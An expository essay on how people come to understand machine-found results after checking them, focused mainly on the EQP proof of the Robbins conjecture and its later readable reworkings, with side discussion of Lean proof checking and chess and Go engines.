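# Recovering human understanding from machine proofs and strategies after the fact

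## What is the difference between checking a result and understanding it?

Computer programs now produce mathematical proofs and game strategies that people can check before anyone understands them. Checking here means establishing that a result is correct, or that a strategy is strong, without needing to know why. Understanding means being able to follow the result, explain why it holds, reproduce it and apply its idea to new cases. Recovery means gaining that understanding after the result has been checked.

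Three cases are old enough for researchers to have studied what came next. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture. The conjecture, from the 1930s, was that three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The proof was a list of equations, and a reader could confirm every line without seeing any underlying idea. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, learned chess without seeing a human game and outplayed the leading conventional program. Researchers later extracted ideas from its network and tried to teach them to grandmasters. In 2016 DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players alive, by four games to one. Commentators at first took one of its moves for a mistake. Go professionals have trained with such programs ever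 since, and their game records show how their play changed.

### How a program checks a proof

A formal proof is a proof written in enough detail that a program can check every step. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition that David Hilbert arrived at about a century ago. The proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an agreed axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier lines, A and "A implies B". A proof checker tests each line against this rule, without any information about what the statements mean.

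Finding a proof is far harder than checking one. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with ten possible moves at each. A program searching for the proof faces up to 10²⁰ sequences, while a program checking the finished proof reads 20 lines. The search program therefore needs guesswork, shortcuts and a lot of code, some of which will have bugs. These bugs don't affect the verdict, because the checker rejects any invalid proof they produce. This is why *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), a paper on verifying cryptographic software, doesn't require readers to trust the rest of the system.

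Most formal proofs of 2025 and 2026 are in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant (software for writing and checking formal proofs). Lean replaces Hilbert's list with a more compact form in which a statement is a type, a proof is code, and the checker, or kernel, checks whether the code has that type. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), which applies Lean to patents, puts the kernel at about 5,000 lines of code and the software around it at millions.

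The gap between checking a proof and understanding it can now be very wide. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line, AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the primes are distributed. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that an independent checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it on four criteria: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and several checkers accept the proof. None of these criteria requires anyone to be able to explain the proof. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, rebuilt the whole archive from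 source over 52 hours and disclaimed any understanding of its mathematics.

People still have to trust the checker, among other things. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that a bug that lets the kernel accept a false statement is fatal, because every statement follows from one contradiction. Such bugs were very rare for years. Then AI models became good at finding them, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of discoveries in 2026, in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. The Lean developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers (there are now 36) and by building checkers that come with formal proofs of their own. A false theorem would have to get past every checker people run on it, and the checkers don't share their code.

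A person also has to read the formal statement and decide whether it says what was meant, because no checker can do this. Fermat's Last Theorem says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so someone who writes "natural numbers" and forgets "positive" has written a false statement. A program could then refute it in a line or two, and the kernel would accept the refutation. The formal statement is usually short. For the Riemann hypothesis it takes a few lines, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it in print more than a year before the proof arrived.

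A kernel can check a theorem without anyone having to trust, or even understand, the intermediate steps. Nielsen, a critic of the Riemann archive, noticed that it contains a condition with a geometric name whose definition is just "True", and concluded that the proof was an empty tautology. Schiller confirmed the observation but rejected the conclusion. A valid proof that 5 = 2 + 3 stays valid if it also includes the useless fact that True is true. This is logically correct, but it also shows how little a reader learns from a kernel's approval. The approval covers the theorem, and a proof can pass even if its intermediate steps are meaningless to a human or badly misnamed.

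### How people check a strategy

AlphaGo and AlphaZero both combine neural networks with a search. The network rates the possible moves in a position and estimates the chance of winning. (AlphaGo used separate networks for the two jobs.) The search looks ahead, mostly along the moves the network rates highly, and combines the estimates from the positions it reaches. Both programs train by playing against themselves, and the network is then adjusted towards the moves the search rated highly and the results that followed. A better network improves the search, which supplies better games to learn from. AlphaGo started from records of human games, while AlphaZero started from the rules and random moves.

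An engine is a program that plays chess or Go and estimates each side's chance of winning. Its strategy is stored in a huge set of numbers, and Nesterov points out that nobody can look at them and explain what chess insight wins the game. There is no list of steps to inspect, so people check the strategy by its results.

In 2018 DeepMind reported a match of 1,000 games between AlphaZero and Stockfish, then the leading conventional chess program. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839, scoring 57.45% with draws counted as half a win. If two equal players drew that often, luck would typically move the score about 0.6 percentage points from 50%. AlphaZero finished 7.45 points above 50%, which is very strong evidence that it was better than Stockfish under those conditions.

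People check a single move by looking at an engine's evaluations. An engine might estimate White's winning chances at 56% with the best move and 49% with the move White chose, a loss of seven percentage points. The Go studies base their scores for decision quality on such differences. But the engine's estimate is based on engine-strength play after the move. A move that gives AlphaZero a 56% chance of winning may give a much lower chance to a person who cannot find the continuation.

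None of this proves that a move is best. To do that, a program would have to cover every reply. Programs have done so for chess endings with seven pieces or fewer, and stored the answers. But chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰, so everywhere else the check covers only a sample and can miss things. Around 2022, a team led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go engine far stronger than any human. It won more than nine games in ten by steering KataGo into an encircled shape that KataGo misjudged. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the technique and beat a top engine in 14 games out of 15. The engines' excellent win rates hadn't revealed this weakness. A sound formal proof of a theorem also covers the cases that nobody has tried.

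### What a check leaves out

Mathematicians noticed long before computers that a person can verify a proof and still not understand it. Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that most readers want more than correct steps; they want to know why the steps come in this order and no other. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, has a good small example. Take two numbers that are each a sum of two squares, such as 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2². Their product is again a sum of two squares: 65 = 7² + 4². This always happens, because

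(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Anyone who knows school algebra can multiply out both sides and see that they agree. The usual proof gets from the left side to the right by adding 2abcd in one place and subtracting it in another. The step is valid, but nothing in the proof shows why anybody would think of it. At this point, a reader is certain that the result is true but has no idea why.

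The best-known argument for wanting more than certainty is in the geometer William Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and thought that the usual question, how they prove theorems, assumed too much. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a massive computer calculation, which led to controversy. Thurston thought that few people doubted the theorem, and that critics were unhappy because they still wanted to understand it. He compared this to beginners who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they have no use for the printout.

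Thurston had a stake in the matter. He wrote the essay in reply to an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn that had used his own work as an example of speculation running ahead of proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget this context. The essay's most telling evidence is Thurston's admission about his own early work. As a young man he proved theorem after theorem about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, and wrote them up in a dense style for readers who already shared the background. Within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to stay away. Thurston had supposed that people wanted answers, and came to think that they wanted "personal understanding" more. Because those theorems were correct and proved by a human, they show that the problem of results nobody can absorb is older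 than AI.

Jaffe and Quinn complained in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that all this steered the discussion away from reliability. Thurston's own example of a healthy process supports their complaint. He cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts came to believe because of its main ideas, well before anyone could check the details. A serious gap then turned up, and Wiles needed Richard Taylor's help and another year to close it. Correctness does not guarantee understanding, and this case shows that the reverse is also true, since the experts understood a good deal of the proof while it was still wrong.

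### Four tests of understanding

Philosophers have tried to explain what the reader of the two-squares proof is missing. Avigad describes understanding a proof as a set of abilities: justifying the steps, outlining the argument, pointing to the key idea, and discovering similar proofs. Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, instead describe how a reader comes to understand a proof. They hold that a proof has a tree-shaped plan, with the theorem at the root and each goal branching into smaller goals. To understand the proof, a reader must reconstruct the tree and be able to work out independently why each goal splits the way it does. The reader of the two-squares proof has the tree but lacks the reason for the 2abcd. On this account, understanding can be partial, and one can identify which branches are missing.

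The two accounts fit together, and between them they suggest four tests, in rising order of difficulty:

1. Following: the person can confirm that each step is correct.
2. Explaining: the person can say why the result holds and which idea does the work.
3. Reproducing: the person can rebuild the result from a few ideas, without the text and without having memorised it.
4. Applying: the person can use the idea on a case that the original does not cover.

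The reader in the two-squares example can follow the proof but can't explain why the product of two sums of two squares is itself a sum of two squares. The explanation uses the number i, the square root of −1. a² + b² factors as (a + bi)(a − bi), which mathematicians call the norm of a + bi. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so if two numbers are norms, their product is also a norm, and therefore a sum of two squares.

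The formula is now easy to reproduce without memorizing it. Multiplying 2 + i by 3 + 2i gives 4 + 7i, so 65 = 4² + 7². Multiplying 2 + i by 3 − 2i gives 8 − i, so 65 is also 8² + 1². The same argument applies to numbers of the form a² + 2b², with the square root of −2 in place of i. For example, 3 = 1² + 2·1² and 11 = 3² + 2·1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2·4². No formula of this kind can exist for sums of three squares, because 3 and 5 are both sums of three squares (zero allowed) but 15 is not.

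Hamami and Morris might object to the test of applying. They attribute some of the abilities on Avigad's list, such as finding natural examples, to general mathematical skill, and a strong mathematician will do better on new cases whatever the proof. But Avigad's and Thurston's views both support the test. Thurston says that a breakthrough usually brings a new way of thinking, and that effective ways of thinking tend to work in more than one situation. The test is also worth keeping because it is the hardest of the four to pass by memory alone.

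The tests carry over to games with small changes. A player follows an engine's move by playing through the variations behind it, explains it by stating its purpose, reproduces it by working it out at the board from the idea behind it, and applies it by finding the analogous move in an unfamiliar position. The order of the tests is looser than in mathematics, because a player can copy an engine's opening moves and win with them for years without being able to state their purpose.

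Machine proofs also pose a problem for the view that understanding a proof means reconstructing its plan, because a machine proof may have had no plan. Hamami and Morris reply that a reader can proceed as if a rational author had written the proof and build a plan that fits, even if the machine found the proof another way. Their reply is convincing for proofs like their example, a short induction by a language model that could have come from a textbook. It is less clear that it works for EQP, which found its proof by substituting equations into one another until the right one appeared.

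## How did a program prove the Robbins conjecture, and how was the proof checked?

Textbooks usually give about ten rules for Boolean algebra. In 1933 the mathematician Edward Huntington published three that are enough to derive the rest. They use only "or", written +, and "not", written n:

Commutativity means that the order of a sum doesn't matter:

x + y = y + x

Associativity means that the grouping doesn't matter either:

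(x + y) + z = x + (y + z)

The third rule is known as Huntington's equation:

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

"x and y" can be written as n(n(x) + n(y)), so "and" doesn't need its own symbol. Huntington's equation therefore means that x is the same as "x and not y, or x and y". For example, the people who own a car are those who own a car but no bicycle, together with those who own both.

Soon afterwards Huntington's student Herbert Robbins conjectured that a slightly shorter equation could replace the third:

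n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x (Robbins's equation)

This has four n's where Huntington's has five. It says that x is the same as "x or y, and also x or not y". With 0 for false and 1 for true, there are only four cases to try:

| x | y | n(x + y) | n(x + n(y)) | sum of the two | n of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

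The last column matches the first, so Robbins's equation is true for 0 and 1. Any equation that holds for these two values holds in every Boolean algebra, which proves one direction.

The other direction was the hard one. A Robbins algebra is any set of objects with operations + and n that satisfy commutativity, associativity and Robbins's equation. A proof about all such algebras can't assume that x + x = x, or that two n's cancel, without first deriving it. The question was whether every Robbins algebra is Boolean, that is, whether Huntington's equation follows from the other three. Neither Robbins nor Huntington could find a proof or a counterexample. Alfred Tarski, a leading twentieth-century logician, later took up the problem and gave it to many students and colleagues, and it stayed open for about sixty years.

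### The easy case

Suppose for a moment that two n's do cancel, so that n(n(x)) = x for every x. Then the proof is short. Robbins's equation holds for all values of x, so it still holds with n(x) in place of x:

n(n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y))) = n(x)

Now apply n to both sides. On the left, the two outermost n's cancel. On the right, n(n(x)) is x. What remains is

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

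and this is Huntington's equation.

A reader who has seen this proof once can pass all four tests of understanding. The steps are easy to follow. The proof works because substituting n(x) for x in Robbins's equation gives Huntington's equation with an extra n around each side, and the assumption removes the extra n. Anyone who remembers this can reproduce the proof.

The same idea shows that every finite Robbins algebra is Boolean, a case the proof doesn't mention. Let H be the left side of Huntington's equation. The substitution shows that n(H) = n(x) in every Robbins algebra, and if the algebra is finite, it follows that H = x. Robbins's equation writes every element x as n of something, so n reaches every element. If n sent two different elements of a finite algebra to the same value, it would have fewer values than the algebra has elements and couldn't reach them all. So n(H) = n(x) implies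 H = x, which is Huntington's equation, and the algebra is Boolean.

The argument fails for infinite sets. For example, halving whole numbers and rounding down produces every whole number, but sends both 2 and 3 to 1. Any non-Boolean Robbins algebra would therefore have to be infinite, as Winker (1990) pointed out in *Robbins Algebra* while the problem was still open. The whole difficulty was removing one n from an equation between elements of an infinite algebra.

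### Winker's conditions

Steve Winker learned of the problem in 1979 from an academic advisor, J. Berman. Giving the problem directly to a theorem prover didn't help, because the program just produced a large number of consequences. Larry Wos, who worked on automated reasoning at Argonne, suggested that Winker instead look for extra properties that would make a Robbins algebra Boolean, and then try to show that every Robbins algebra has one of them.

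The rule n(n(x)) = x is one such property. Others are that x + x = x for every x, and that there is a zero, an element 0 with x + 0 = x for every x. McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, says that Argonne's programs showed easily that each of these is enough. But they are strong demands, since each has to hold for every x. Winker found much weaker ones that were still enough:

- There is an element C with C + C = C.
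- There are elements C and D with C + D = C. This is the first Winker condition.
- There are elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C). This is the second Winker condition.

In a Boolean algebra, C + D = C means that D adds nothing to C, and one can always find such a pair by taking C and D to be the same element. The second condition is weaker still, because it allows C + D and C to be different elements as long as n sends them to the same element. Applying n to both sides of the first condition gives the second, but going back requires removing an n, which is the original difficulty again.

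Winker removed it by hand in the early 1980s, using insight from theorem provers' searches. *Robbins Algebra Lemmas* (McCune, 1996) shows how the three results build on each other. The proof for the second condition uses the result for the first, which in turn uses the result for C + C = C. After Winker's work, proving the Robbins conjecture only required showing that every Robbins algebra contains a pair C and D with n(C + D) = n(C).

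This was especially helpful to a program. Huntington's equation is a single target, and a search that runs for a month without deriving it has failed. The second Winker condition offers infinitely many targets, because proving it for any one pair of expressions C and D is enough. It was also a safe target, because the condition holds in every Boolean algebra, so a suitable pair had to exist if the conjecture was true.

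Winker's work was hard to automate. Computers did not prove that the first condition is sufficient until 1992, or that the second is until 1996. McCune (1997), in *33 Basic Test Problems*, presents both proofs as the first found by computer. (The chapter still calls the Robbins problem open because McCune wrote it before the solution, although the book came out afterward.) *Robbins Algebra Lemmas* records running times for later versions of the two proofs. The first took 1,902 seconds, about half an hour, and the second took 608,688 seconds, about seven days. The final step, from the Robbins equation to the second condition, took about eight days. By that measure, a large part of the difficulty lay in work Winker had already done.

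### How EQP searched

EQP, short for "equational prover", keeps a growing collection of equations and makes new ones by substituting one equation into another. It looks for a part of one equation that it can make identical to one side of a second equation by choosing values for the variables. Then it replaces that part with the other side of the second equation.

Here is a real step, from the version of the proof that McCune published in 1997. It starts from Robbins's equation alone, with the letters renamed and the terms reordered:

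n(n(n(a) + b) + n(a + b)) = b

EQP compares two copies of this equation and asks whether the inner part n(n(a) + b) of one copy can match the whole left side of the other. It can, if a is x + y and b is n(n(x) + y). The first copy then becomes

n( n(n(x + y) + n(n(x) + y)) + n(x + y + n(n(x) + y)) ) = n(n(x) + y)

The first term inside the outer brackets, n(n(x + y) + n(n(x) + y)), is now the left side of Robbins's equation for x and y, apart from the order of its terms. So it equals y, and EQP can replace it:

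n( y + n(x + y + n(n(x) + y)) ) = n(n(x) + y)

This is a new fact about every Robbins algebra. EQP adds it to the collection and can combine it with everything else there. The parts also match in a second way, with n(x) + y for a and n(x + y) for b, which gives another new equation.

EQP handles commutativity and associativity inside the matching itself, a method called associative-commutative unification. It treats x + y + z and z + (y + x) as one expression, so it doesn't store reordered copies or need a separate step to swap two terms. However, two sums can match in an enormous number of ways. Hurd, in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, gives the example of x + x + x and y + z + u + v, which have 1,044,569 matches. EQP can use a shortcut that keeps only the simplest matches, which leaves 139 in this example.

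The shortcut can throw away every path to a proof, but it can't create a false proof, since each match that remains is still valid. The same is true of the limit on the length of equations. For the successful search, McCune set this limit at 70, measured roughly in symbols, and EQP discarded anything longer.

Two other techniques save work without this risk. If EQP has an equation that turns a long expression into a shorter one, it can use that equation to simplify others wherever it applies. EQP can also avoid substituting into the part of an equation that an earlier substitution has just introduced, because it could have made the same change before that substitution.

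EQP worked by contradiction. McCune entered Robbins's equation and the denial of the second Winker condition. This denial states that n(x + y) never equals n(x). If EQP derived any equation of the form n(C + D) = n(C), that equation would contradict the denial, and the steps leading to it would be the proof. McCune gave EQP no hints about what C and D might be.

### The successful run

EQP found the proof on October 10, 1996, after running for about eight days on an RS/6000, an IBM workstation processor, and using about 30 megabytes of memory. It ran as a background job, and according to Beeson's *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, nobody noticed until a day later that it had succeeded.

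McCune's Encyclopedia of Mathematics article, *Robbins equation*, describes fourteen searches, each lasting several days, that took about five weeks of computer time in total. Across these searches, McCune varied the length limit, switched the matching shortcut and the restriction on substitutions on or off, and changed how EQP chose which equations to combine next. Press coverage made this sound like a single run. In a *New York Times* passage quoted in the 1996 forum post *breakthrough in AI*, McCune gives the conjecture to EQP on October 2 and the computer produces a proof eight days later.

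In a 1997 conference paper, quoted in Marciszewski's *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (1997), McCune called the solution automatic in the sense that the user didn't know it, but said that finding it took more than "pushing a button". The user ran the program, looked at the output, adjusted the settings and ran it again, aiming for what McCune called a "well-behaved search". Several searches eventually succeeded.

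This description seems fair, because McCune steered the search by its general behaviour and did not supply steps of the argument. A person tuning the settings could see that EQP was producing too many long equations without knowing which ones mattered. People contributed a great deal, including Winker's target, the design of the matching and five weeks of adjustments. But none of this required anyone to know how the proof would go, so when EQP found it, McCune was in much the same position as any other reader.

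The page accompanying McCune's 1997 journal paper, *Solution of the Robbins Problem*, lists a later search that proved the first Winker condition, so the proof no longer needed Winker's result for the second condition. The same search produced a direct proof of Huntington's equation.

### How people checked the proof

Beeson writes that the proof was fifteen lines long and that people could check it easily. For this reason, Beeson says, there was no dispute like the one over the four-colour theorem, where the computer had worked through well over a thousand cases.

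Filling in the details of EQP's proof is harder than "easily" suggests. Each line gives a new equation and the earlier equations it came from, but the reader has to find the substitution. In the step above, that meant substituting n(n(x) + y) for b, with Robbins's equation as the only source. Later steps combine much longer equations. The proof also doesn't show when terms are reordered, because EQP does this during matching. A patient reader can fill all this in, but it takes effort, and people make mistakes in this kind of work.

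McCune did not want to rely on the program that found the proof, and wrote in the announcement that "proofs found by programs are always questionable." Argonne's practice was to have a prover write out a proof object, a record detailed enough for a very simple separate program to check, much as Lean's kernel checks proofs today.

But EQP could not yet write proof objects. Argonne's older prover, Otter, could, but it had no built-in handling of commutativity and associativity. It treated them as ordinary equations, so swapping two terms took a separate step. People had tried for years to solve the Robbins problem with Otter and failed, so McCune used EQP's proof as a guide. For the 1997 version, he gave Otter 40 equations as hints, and it only had to get from one to the next. Two of the 40 are versions of the equation derived above that differ only in the order of x + y, a difference EQP could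 ignore because it had commutativity built in.

Otter produced a complete proof object, and the simple program accepted it. The proof of the conjecture also depended on Winker's results, which McCune had checked in the same way. Otter took about 20 seconds to prove the result about C + C = C. It took about 25 minutes to prove the step from the first Winker condition to such a C, in a search that McCune had heavily restricted.

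Otter's proof object meant that nobody had to trust EQP. The statement was also easy to confirm, since any mathematician could compare its three short equations with the ones from the 1930s. People checked the proof by hand, and several independent programs confirmed it. *A Complete Proof of the Robbins Conjecture* (Wampler-Doty, 2026) now formalizes the whole argument, including Winker's part, in the proof assistant Isabelle. The equation derived above is one of its lemmas.

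### What people knew when they accepted it

On December 10, 1996, *The New York Times* reported the proof on its front page and wrote that it "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it". Robbins, then 81, was glad to have lived long enough to see it. Some people wondered whether mathematicians had ever given the problem their best effort, but Beeson notes that none of these critics could find a proof of their own, and Tarski had certainly tried.

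Hurd calls the Robbins proof the first time a computer had found a checkable proof of something that "real mathematicians" had failed to prove, which is probably too strong. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* disputes the newspaper's claim that earlier conjectures proved by computer had been easy, and says that many of those proofs were quite difficult. It also says that Argonne knew of a few theoretical applications of the theorem, concerning the size of axiom systems, and no practical ones.

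So people knew, on excellent grounds, that the conjecture was true. They could also explain why it holds for finite algebras, and why a pair satisfying Winker's condition would be enough. But they couldn't explain why every Robbins algebra contains such a pair, which was the part EQP had added.

The last line of the 1997 version shows the problem. Write 2x for x + x and 3x for x + x + x. The line is

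n(n(3x) + x) + 2x = 2x

This is the first Winker condition, with 2x as C and n(n(3x) + x) as D. It is obvious in a Boolean algebra, where 3x equals x. D is then "not (not x or x)", which is always false, and adding something false to 2x changes nothing. But a reader can't assume that the algebra is Boolean, because the proof is meant to establish that. In a Robbins algebra that might not be Boolean, 3x could differ from x, and D could be almost anything.

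The proof does show that D has the required property. Some lines earlier it reaches the equation n(n(n(3x) + x) + 5x) = n(3x), which is already a case of the second Winker condition, with 3x as C and D + 2x as the second element. A few more substitutions turn this into the last line. Each is valid, but nothing on the page indicates why anyone would think of n(n(3x) + x), or why it takes three copies of x. A reader might make the same complaint about the 2abcd in the two-squares proof, but complex numbers explain that term, and in 1996 nobody had an equivalent explanation for the Robbins proof.

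The people who accepted the proof could follow it with effort, but could reproduce it only from the printed equations. Readable versions came later. McCune wrote in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics that, as of 2000, mathematicians and logicians had studied EQP's proofs carefully but gained little insight into the problem, and that every known proof of the conjecture was still based on EQP's.

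## How was the Robbins proof made readable?

Readers of EQP's proof had to find the substitution behind each line and work out why anyone would make it. People found the substitutions within months, but explaining the reasons for them took years, and one part of that explanation is still missing.

### Filling in the steps

McCune's 1997 article cut down the amount to read, because its proof no longer needed Winker's result for the second condition.

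The remaining lines still lacked detail. Fitelson (1997), in *Proof of Robbins' Conjecture*, used Mathematica, a program that manipulates formulas, to work out each step in full. Fitelson thought that doing this entirely by hand was nearly impossible. The notebook is dated 20 January 1997, about three months after EQP's successful run, and an article followed in 1998.

Programs also helped with the layout. In 1997, Marciszewski pointed readers to a version of Otter's proof that a system called ILF had restructured. Otter's proof spelled out every reordering of terms, so there was plenty to tidy. But tidying can't add a purpose that the original lacks, and after all this work a reader could confirm every line without knowing where the proof was going.

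### Dahn's abbreviations

Bernd Dahn manually reworked EQP's proof to make it more readable, according to *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016). His seven-page revision appeared in the *Journal of Algebra* in 1998. *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras* (Grabowski, 2001) then formalized Dahn's argument in the proof assistant Mizar as twenty short lemmas. Everything EQP contributed fits on about a page with the substitutions filled in.

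The most useful abbreviation is

δ(x, y) = n(n(x) + y)

In a Boolean algebra this means "x but not y". If x stands for car owners and y for bicycle owners, δ(x, y) is the people with a car and no bicycle. Robbins's equation, with its letters renamed, becomes

δ(x + y, δ(x, y)) = y

If you start with everyone who owns a car or a bicycle and remove those who own a car but no bicycle, you are left with the bicycle owners. The equation also gives a rule for making new equations, which I'll call the swap rule: if δ(a, b) = c, then δ(a + b, c) = b.

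The second abbreviation is x₀ = δ(x, x), or "x but not x". In a Boolean algebra this is zero. In a Robbins algebra it is only a would-be zero, because nobody may assume yet that adding it changes nothing. Starting from its definition and applying the swap rule again and again gives a ladder of equations:

- δ(x, x) = x₀
- δ(2x, x₀) = x
- δ(x₀ + 2x, x) = x₀
- δ(x₀ + 3x, x₀) = x
- δ(2x₀ + 3x, x) = x₀
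- δ(2x₀ + 4x, x₀) = x

Write A for x₀ + 3x and B for 2x₀ + 4x. The ladder shows that removing x₀ from either of them leaves x. Suppose for the moment that the reverse also holds for A, so that removing x leaves x₀:

δ(A, x) = x₀

Two more uses of the swap rule carry this from A to x₀ + 4x and then to B, so δ(B, x) = x₀ as well. A and B now behave in the same way towards both x and x₀, and this forces n(A) and n(B) to be equal. To see why, let β = n(A) + n(B) + x, and put n(B) + x and n(A) into Robbins's equation:

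δ(β, δ(n(B) + x, n(A))) = n(A)

The inner part is n(δ(B, x) + n(A)) by the definition of δ. This equals n(x₀ + n(A)) = δ(A, x₀) = x, so δ(β, x) = n(A). Exchanging A and B in this argument gives δ(β, x) = n(B), so n(A) = n(B). Since B = A + (x₀ + x), this is the second Winker condition with C = A and D = x₀ + x.

The equation δ(A, x) = x₀ still needs a proof, and it is the hard part. One derivation uses the helper expression W = n(A) + n(2x) + x₀ + x:

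1. Put n(A) + x₀ and x into Robbins's equation. The result simplifies to δ(n(A) + x₀ + x, n(2x)) = x, and the swap rule turns it into δ(W, x) = n(2x).
2. Put 2x and x₀ + x, whose sum is A, into Robbins's equation. The result is δ(n(2x) + x₀ + x, n(A)) = x₀ + x, and the swap rule turns it into δ(W, x₀ + x) = n(A).
3. Put n(W) + x and x₀ into Robbins's equation. By step 1, the inner part is n(n(2x) + x₀) = δ(2x, x₀) = x. By step 2, the left side is then n(n(A) + x), which is δ(A, x). The right side is x₀.

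Dahn's abbreviations also clarify McCune's version. The sample step in the previous section, n(y + n(x + y + n(n(x) + y))) = n(n(x) + y), is the swap rule applied once to Robbins's equation. The term n(n(3x) + x) in McCune's last line is δ(3x, x), "3x but not x", which is another would-be zero. Dahn builds one from a single x, so the three copies of x in McCune's term weren't essential.

### Kauffman's boxes

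Louis Kauffman, a mathematician at the University of Illinois at Chicago, thought the main obstacle was the notation. In *The Robbins problem* (2001), he argued that a suitable notation lets people enter a domain that had "heretofore been only accessible to computers".

In Kauffman's *Box Algebra, Boundary Mathematics, Logic and Laws of Form*, a box around an expression means "not", and two expressions side by side mean "or". Square brackets can stand in for the boxes. Translated with this dictionary, Robbins's equation is

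[[[a] b] [a b]] = b

Here is the sample step again, first in McCune's notation and then in brackets:

n(y + n(x + y + n(n(x) + y))) = n(n(x) + y)

[y [x y [[x] y]]] = [[x] y]

The second version has eleven fewer symbols, because six n's and five plus signs have gone. It is also easier to see that the whole right side sits intact inside the left. The derivation benefits in the same way. Putting x y for a and [[x] y] for b in Robbins's equation gives

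[[[x y] [[x] y]] [x y [[x] y]]] = [[x] y]

The first large box inside the outer one is a complete copy of Robbins's pattern for x and y, except that its two parts are in a different order, which has no meaning on a flat page. So y can replace the box. This match would be harder to find among n's, plus signs and round brackets.

But the translation goes symbol by symbol, so it leaves the argument unchanged, and a reader still can't see from the boxes why each substitution was chosen. Dahn's δ is more helpful because it means "x but not y", which a reader can reason with. The dates don't support Kauffman's claim either, since Fitelson had explained the steps four years earlier and Dahn had published a readable proof three years earlier.

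A much shorter bracket proof supports Kauffman less than it first seems to, because its notation includes a zero. *Metamath derivations of the Primary Algebra from G. Spencer-Brown's Laws of Form* derives Huntington's equation from Robbins's in 31 lines, and a small checker called Metamath accepts the proof. The system counts empty space as an expression, so a variable can stand for nothing. Writing nothing next to x leaves x, so empty space is a zero. Argonne's programs had already shown that a zero is enough to make a Robbins algebra Boolean.

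The same proof is just as short in ordinary notation. Suppose x + 0 = x for every x. Putting 0 for y in n(n(n(x) + y) + n(x + y)) = y gives n(n(n(x)) + n(x)) = 0. Every element p is n of something, so n(n(p) + p) = 0 for every p. Now use Robbins's equation twice more, dropping the term that equals 0 each time:

- With n(p) for x and p for y, it gives n(n(n(n(p)) + p)) = p.
- With p for x and n(n(p)) for y, it gives n(n(p + n(n(p)))) = n(n(p)).

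The left sides are equal, so n(n(p)) = p, and the easy case from the previous section finishes the proof. The argument depends on the zero, and the brackets only make it easy to assume one without noticing. In his article, Kauffman sets out to fill in EQP's own proof, so this objection applies to the Metamath shortcut and not to his argument.

The Metamath page does contain good evidence for a weaker version of the claim, that good notation can remove a lot of clutter even if it can't supply the idea. The page has to state commutativity explicitly because brackets written on a line have an order, unlike boxes drawn on a page. As a result, the proof of one theorem takes 41 steps, and the page calls this full version practically unreadable. Leaving out the rearrangements and routine substitutions reduces it to 11 steps.

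### One proof from start to finish

EQP's first proof and Dahn's revision of it both proved only a Winker condition. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) stresses that this was not what Robbins had asked. EQP later derived Huntington's equation directly, but readers of Dahn's version still needed Winker's proof that this condition makes a Robbins algebra Boolean, in a compatible notation.

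Robert Veroff and Allen Mann both joined the halves of the proof, but only Mann's version is easier for a person to read. Veroff's page *Robbins Algebra*, from June 2002, replaces the usual sequence of proofs with a single Otter derivation of Huntington's equation. The single file is convenient for a proof checker, which can go through it from top to bottom, but it is harder for a person to follow because the intermediate results were the only landmarks.

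Mann's *A Complete Proof of the Robbins Conjecture* (2003) kept the landmarks. Wampler-Doty's Isabelle formalization, first released in May 2010, follows it and divides the argument into six "movements":

1. Find a pair with C + D = C. This is McCune's last line, with 2x as C.
2. Use the pair to build an element that equals its own double.
3. Use that element to build a zero for the whole algebra.
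4. Show that x + x = x for every x.
5. Show that n(n(x)) = x for every x.
6. Derive Huntington's equation.

Hamami and Morris ask a reader to reconstruct this kind of plan. In the first movement, D acts as a zero for one particular element and perhaps for no other. The next two movements turn this local zero into one that works for every element. The second constructs an element γ for which 6γ = 3γ, so adding 3γ to itself leaves it unchanged. Once the third movement has produced a zero, the familiar laws follow quickly.

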